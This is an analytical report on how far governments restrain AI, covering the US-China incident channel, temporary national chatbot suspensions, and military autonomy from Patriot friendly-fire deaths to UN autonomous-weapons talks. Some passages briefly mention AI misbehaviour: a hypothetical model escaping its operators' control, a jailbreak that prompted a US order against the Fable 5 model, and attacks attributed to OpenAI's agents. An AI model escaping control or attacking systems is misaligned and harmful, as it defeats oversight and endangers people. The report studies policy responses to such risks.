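In the autumn of 2026, the American government's position was that AI needed watching but not slowing. Trump rejected "globalist regulation" at the Shenzhen summit in November. VOA, an American government broadcaster, reported that he also called AI "almost completely good" there, but conceded that it had "some bad elements" and said "we have to be careful". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already ruled out international control, writing in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States had also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to regulate AI.

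Some members of Congress disagreed. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, wrote in November that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that it could not wait until 2027 to do so.

China's official language was more cautious, but it did not call for a slowdown either. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). A country can hold that view and still develop AI as fast as possible. China also objected to the limits on remote access to chips that the United States had announced three days earlier.

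After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced that the US and China had agreed to a Super Intelligence Dialogue and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The dialogue, named using Trump's preferred term for AI, was to meet by November. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

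Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plan in more detail on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings. But he said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

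The Shenzhen meeting took this only a little further. The Chinese summary promised greater cooperation on AI, and the United States had not yet published its own when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared. Bessent later described an understanding about keeping humans involved in military decisions, but it was not in any written statement. The two presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

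In these announcements, neither country accepted a limit on the size or ability of the models it trains, or promised to pause, withdraw any system or admit inspectors. They published no binding duty to report accidents, although governments had accepted one for nuclear accidents within five months of Chernobyl. This is a very modest result, although the staged plan that Scher and colleagues suggest would also begin with a hotline.

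An alert channel could still affect the race. If China told the United States that one of its models had escaped its operators' control, American officials might raise their own estimate of the danger. Each side would also know that the other was worried, which in the worked example can be enough for both to hold back. But a government that reports a failure exposes a weakness to its main competitor, which may suspect a trick. Without agreed rules about what to report, officials who would rather keep quiet can easily decide that an incident wasn't serious enough to report.

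### Suspensions in other countries

Several governments have suspended a chatbot within their borders. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. A leak had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details, and the authority also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it on 28 April after explaining its use of data more clearly, letting people object to that use, and asking users to confirm their age.

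In February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its chatbot in South Korea after the country's privacy regulator found that it had not fully complied with the law. People who already had the app could keep using it. Downloads resumed about ten weeks later, once the company had changed its privacy policy.

Indonesia blocked Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed a day later. People had been using Grok to make sexual images of real women and children without their consent. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after the social network X, which hosts Grok, added safeguards. Indonesia restored access on 1 February after X promised in writing to prevent further abuse. Indonesia said it would block Grok again if X broke its promises. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation into the same images but let the service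 continue.

A regulator can also halt one part of a system's development while leaving the system in use. In November 2026, X stopped using certain personal data collected by its Grok Bot agent to train AI, at the request of Ireland's data protection regulator. The data was about people who had not shared it with X themselves, such as someone in a friend's holiday photographs. The regulator said it had no objection to AI agents as such, according to UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data*.

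The table compares the six cases in which a government's order or request held back an AI product.

| Case | Reason | What stopped | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 | Privacy, and no age checks | The service in Italy | 4 weeks | Changes to notices, data rights and age checks |
| South Korea and DeepSeek, 2025 | Privacy | New downloads | About 10 weeks | A revised privacy policy |
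| Indonesia and Grok, 2026 | Sexual images | The service in Indonesia | About 3 weeks | Written promises |
| Malaysia and Grok, 2026 | Sexual images | The service in Malaysia | 12 days | New safeguards |
| United States and Fable 5, 2026 | A jailbreak, and foreign access | The model worldwide, though the order covered only foreigners | 18 days | A new filter and security commitments |
| United States and GPT-5.6, 2026 | Possible misuse in cyberattacks | The general release | About 2 weeks | Testing, and changes to the model's release |

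Each of the six interruptions was short and applied to one product. As with the grounding of the 737 MAX, customers had alternatives in the meantime, so the governments gave up little by acting. But the cases show that governments can act much faster on AI than they did on asbestos or leaded petrol, at least when they can identify the product and the company responsible.

The suspensions may have been short because the companies could fix the problems, or at least promise to. A government might keep a system switched off for much longer if its developer could not make it safe, but none of the six cases tested this. They all concerned either the handling of personal data or what people might do with the system, and no government acted because it feared that the system itself would escape control. Florida's request comes closest, since it cites the attacks by OpenAI's agents and would stop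 new models from being built until someone independent had approved the safeguards.

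## Have states held back from military uses of AI?

Military AI is a harder test of whether states hold back than a three-week chatbot suspension, which requires a government to give up very little. An army that turns down a useful weapon might lose a battle as a result. One reason to expect caution is that a faulty weapon endangers the soldiers who use it.

### Why commanders might be careful

The political scientist Michael Horowitz has studied autonomous weapons for years and oversaw the Pentagon office that revised American policy on them under President Biden. His work, which GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* summarises, concentrates on the weapons' speed and on human control. Armies are attracted to these weapons because they can act faster than people, but worry because they can also leave people with less control.

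In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) writes, "Militaries want their systems to work." A weapon with serious safety flaws doesn't work well, and the officers who rely on it may die if it fails. Leaders also want to decide for themselves when a conflict escalates. Modern armed forces therefore test their weapons thoroughly, and the difficulty of testing AI is one of the main obstacles to the American military adopting it.

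The argument is about weapons that fail, so it gives states no reason to avoid a weapon that works as its owner intends and kills civilians. It also implies that caution will fade as the technology improves. A general who waits for a reliable drone because he doesn't expect to gain from an unreliable one isn't showing restraint.

Horowitz accepts that armies can misjudge what works. He describes a cycle in which people first trust a new technology too much, then too little, and eventually about the right amount. During the first stage, an army that wants effective weapons may deploy a system because it wrongly believes the system works.

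### The Patriot shoot-downs

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, can identify and fire at incoming missiles almost automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 that the system had classified as missiles, killing three airmen. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about 60 seconds to decide, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one.

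The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly and that batteries received little information from other radars. It also found that the Patriot system ran largely automatically and that crews were trained to trust its software. That design suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war the Patriots had only nine missiles to stop, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions. With potentially millions of sightings of friendly aircraft, even a tiny error rate could lead to deaths.

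Commanders soon barred Patriot crews from using the fully automatic mode, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The Defense Science Board recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more control. But the board judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles and expected it to remain the main American air and missile defence well into the future. Ukraine was using Patriots two decades later, and according to unconfirmed reports, one of them caused the loss of a Ukrainian F-16 in August 2024.

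This supports Horowitz up to a point, since the army reduced the weapon's autonomy after it killed people on its own side. The change made crews slower, but this carried little risk at the time because Iraq was firing few missiles and its aircraft never counterattacked. "We ruled the skies in Iraq," said Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. Crews facing dozens of missiles at once would have a much stronger reason to go back to automatic fire.

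The armed forces had also known about one of the faults before the war, because the identification equipment had performed badly in many training exercises. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had pushed hard enough to fix it. Aviation Week reported that US Central Command blamed the loss of the Tornado on a faulty transponder, the device that tells other forces an aircraft is friendly, and found that the Patriot crew had followed its rules. Even if that is right, the rules allowed an aircraft to be shot down because one device had failed.

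*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, helps explain why self-interest didn't prevent this. Contractors write most military software, and the soldiers who will use it often can't comment until it is too late to change the design. An army psychologist who tested an early Patriot interface found it so error-prone that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money.

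In the 1991 Gulf War, a timing error caused a Patriot to miss an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. Technical specialists had already written a correction, but they didn't treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. The soldiers at risk did not decide how quickly to fix the fault. *Machine Failing* also describes a more encouraging case, the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, where developers made accidents less likely by continually revising the software as people used it.

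Horowitz raised a similar worry in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, telling Schneider that the training and incentives that make soldiers careful don't necessarily apply to senior leaders. The Pentagon already has software, such as the Maven Smart System, that combines intelligence for commanders and may increasingly recommend what to do. An overconfident leader could follow bad advice even if no weapon malfunctioned.

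### What American policy requires

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before they are developed or fielded. It does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve every attack.

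In March 2026, Horowitz still described the directive as current policy. He said it governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons, while the duty to use them lawfully comes from separate rules based on the laws of war. On his account, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon is responsible for the result, as he would be with a bow and arrow, and that responsibility would remain even if the Pentagon scrapped the directive.

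Schneider asked what those rules were worth if a defence secretary ignored them. Horowitz answered that the problem would then be whether the Pentagon obeys the law, not AI. That distinction is fair, but it means the rules depend on the Pentagon to restrain itself. The Pentagon can also revise its directive without asking Congress or any other country.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the machine was wrong and reported a malfunction. His decision has become the standard example in arguments for keeping a person in charge.

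Most of the main nuclear powers have accepted that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States said that a human would remain involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment that year. Biden and Xi agreed to the principle of human control in November 2024. The American air force had already decided to put a crew on its new B-21 bomber, partly because the aircraft would carry nuclear weapons.

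Russia is the main exception. The Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system that by most accounts was designed to pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the general staff. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. In 2018 Putin described Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a large nuclear warhead.

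Horowitz explains such differences by how confident a state is that it could retaliate after a surprise attack. A confident state gains little by automating its nuclear forces, but a less confident one may accept the danger. AI could therefore weaken existing restraint. If it helped one country track another's missile submarines and mobile launchers, the second country might come to think that waiting for a human decision was too risky. Horowitz doubts that tracking will become good enough for this soon, because hitting a moving launcher is harder than finding it. He also admits there is little evidence yet about any of these effects.

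Votes in the UN General Assembly show how reluctant these countries are to let others set the rule. The table gives three votes on military AI, the first reported in Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) and the other two in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | Nuclear-armed states against |
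|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a meeting on autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | North Korea, Russia |
| Keep human control of nuclear command systems, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Hold informal talks on military AI, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Six of the nine nuclear-armed states opposed the resolution on nuclear command, including Britain, France and the United States, which had already promised something very similar. The six may have objected to other parts of the text, which covered whole command and communications systems rather than only the decision to launch, and included the eventual goal of eliminating all nuclear weapons. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so the vote did not release any state from an earlier promise. The vote suggests that Britain,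 France and the United States see human control as their own policy, which they are free to define.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The understanding Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 goes beyond nuclear weapons, but nobody has published its terms. The only detailed account comes from Bessent, who told CNBC that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by "SI" (superintelligence, Trump's term for AI). He added that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Rediff, 2026).

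One of these statements covers every military decision and the other only major actions, and neither defines human involvement. If an officer launches a hundred drones that then choose their own targets, a human has been involved, and each strike may be too small to count as major. Xi's call for human control of AI, as Chinese state media reported it, doesn't mention military decisions.

Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, an American policy institute, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. He supports the understanding, but thinks commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments specify which decisions people must make. He expects fatal mistakes to continue until a catastrophic one forces a change.

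### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that also contains the ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 for the review conference they hold every five years. Campaigners wanted them to spend the next year negotiating a binding protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

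Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, and about 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any of the three could block the proposal. Russian objections over procedure also led to the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

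The UN talks ended on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument and then recommend whether it should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the members settled on the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate".

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible, though she acknowledged that people could take a more pessimistic view. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. Nakamitsu has a point, because the experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference, and governments have now told them to finish it. But the members left open whether the instrument would be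 binding.

In October 2026, a month before the conference, 163 states had backed a resolution in the General Assembly's disarmament committee calling for negotiations, Anews reported. That majority could not overrule the opponents in Geneva. Supporters could write a treaty somewhere else, as states did for landmines, but the countries whose weapons matter most would probably not join. The treaty might still make autonomous weapons less respectable, and so make using them more politically damaging.

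Opponents of new rules have some serious arguments. Governments can say that the laws of war already apply to every weapon. Horowitz adds that guided weapons are far more accurate than the area bombing of the Second World War, and that a machine might choose targets better than an exhausted 18-year-old. If he is right, a broad ban could lead to more civilian deaths. The Red Cross replies that people cannot lawfully use a weapon unless they can predict what it will do. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. Such a ban could still allow a system that only shoots down missiles.

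A ban on autonomous weapons would also be easier to break secretly than the ban on blinding lasers, according to an article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. An injury from a laser is evidence that one was used, but a crater doesn't show whether a person or a program chose the target.

### What armies already use

Whether states have held back depends partly on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Horowitz says about 40 armed forces have used such weapons since the early 1980s. His main example is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can track and shoot down missiles by itself when there are too many for its crew to handle. Some older missiles also fly to an area, detect a radar signal and destroy its source without further instructions, with no means of detecting whether the radar is on top of a hospital.

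AI lets a weapon look for a wider range of targets. An armed drone can carry software trained to recognise, say, Russian tanks, and search an area until it finds one. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links to enemy drones, so some crews now steer theirs through long fibre-optic cables, but these can break. Horowitz says some Ukrainian weapons can therefore finish an attack on their own if they lose contact in the last kilometre or so.

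If the pilot picked the tank before losing contact, the software only carries out a human decision, but if the drone has to find a target from a list stored in its memory, the machine makes the choice. The two attacks could look identical on video. According to an Anews explainer, public information doesn't always show how far humans were involved in a particular attack.

A UN panel faced the same difficulty in 2021, when it reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones the year before. The panel said the drones were programmed to attack without a link to an operator, but it did not establish that any had killed someone while operating that way. Weapons with autonomous functions have also been reported in Sudan and the Middle East. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few cases, but not yet widely (WAMC, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer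 robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Campaigners have no obvious reason to understate the problem, so this is useful evidence that most drones still had human pilots in late 2026.

Limited use of autonomous weapons doesn't necessarily show restraint. Armies may be waiting for the software to improve, or may find that a cheap drone with a pilot works well enough. In Ukraine, armies are moving towards autonomy because a drone that depends on a pilot is useless once its signal is jammed.

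### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When neither side gave way, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

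Anthropic said its models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, though it did not oppose them in principle. Horowitz agreed that the models weren't reliable enough. He considered the dispute needless because, as far as he knew, the Pentagon wasn't trying to build such weapons. If he is right, the government punished a company for refusing to help with weapons the government had no plans to build.

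There is a reasonable case for the Pentagon's position. An elected government answers to voters for how it fights, and a supplier that can forbid lawful uses has an unelected say in military decisions. Schneider suspects that surveillance was the harder issue, because the two sides could have found a compromise on weapons. For example, a company could offer its model only through a data centre. A drone that has lost its radio link couldn't use the model, though officers could still use it to plan the attack.

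The dispute is better evidence about who gets to set limits than about what the Pentagon intends to build. Anthropic was the one holding back, and the state pressured it to stop.

### Why nuclear weapons are different

States have accepted human control most readily over nuclear weapons, where they have little to gain from automation and much to lose. On the battlefield, giving up autonomous weapons could mean losing to an enemy that kept them. A drone that attacks the wrong vehicle usually harms only people nearby, and the army that launched it can correct the fault and keep using it, as the United States did with the Patriot missile system.

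Expected advantage doesn't explain everything, however. The United States opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons, but it also opposed the resolution on nuclear command and a promise to Anthropic that, on Horowitz's account, would have changed nothing it planned to do. It dislikes outside limits in general, so its opposition in Geneva doesn't prove that it wants weapons without human control. What armies build is better evidence. Several nuclear powers have kept people in charge of launching nuclear weapons though no treaty requires it, while Ukraine and others are adding autonomy to drones as fast as they can make it work.

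Delay may also make a limit harder to reach. Watts found that states resist restrictions on effective weapons already in service. The experts in Geneva won't make their recommendation until 2028, and by then more armies may have trained and planned around autonomous drones.

None of these governments believed that autonomous drones would destroy their own country. Their refusal to accept a ban shows that they will keep a useful weapon despite the danger to other people, but not that they would deploy an AI system they expected to kill everyone.
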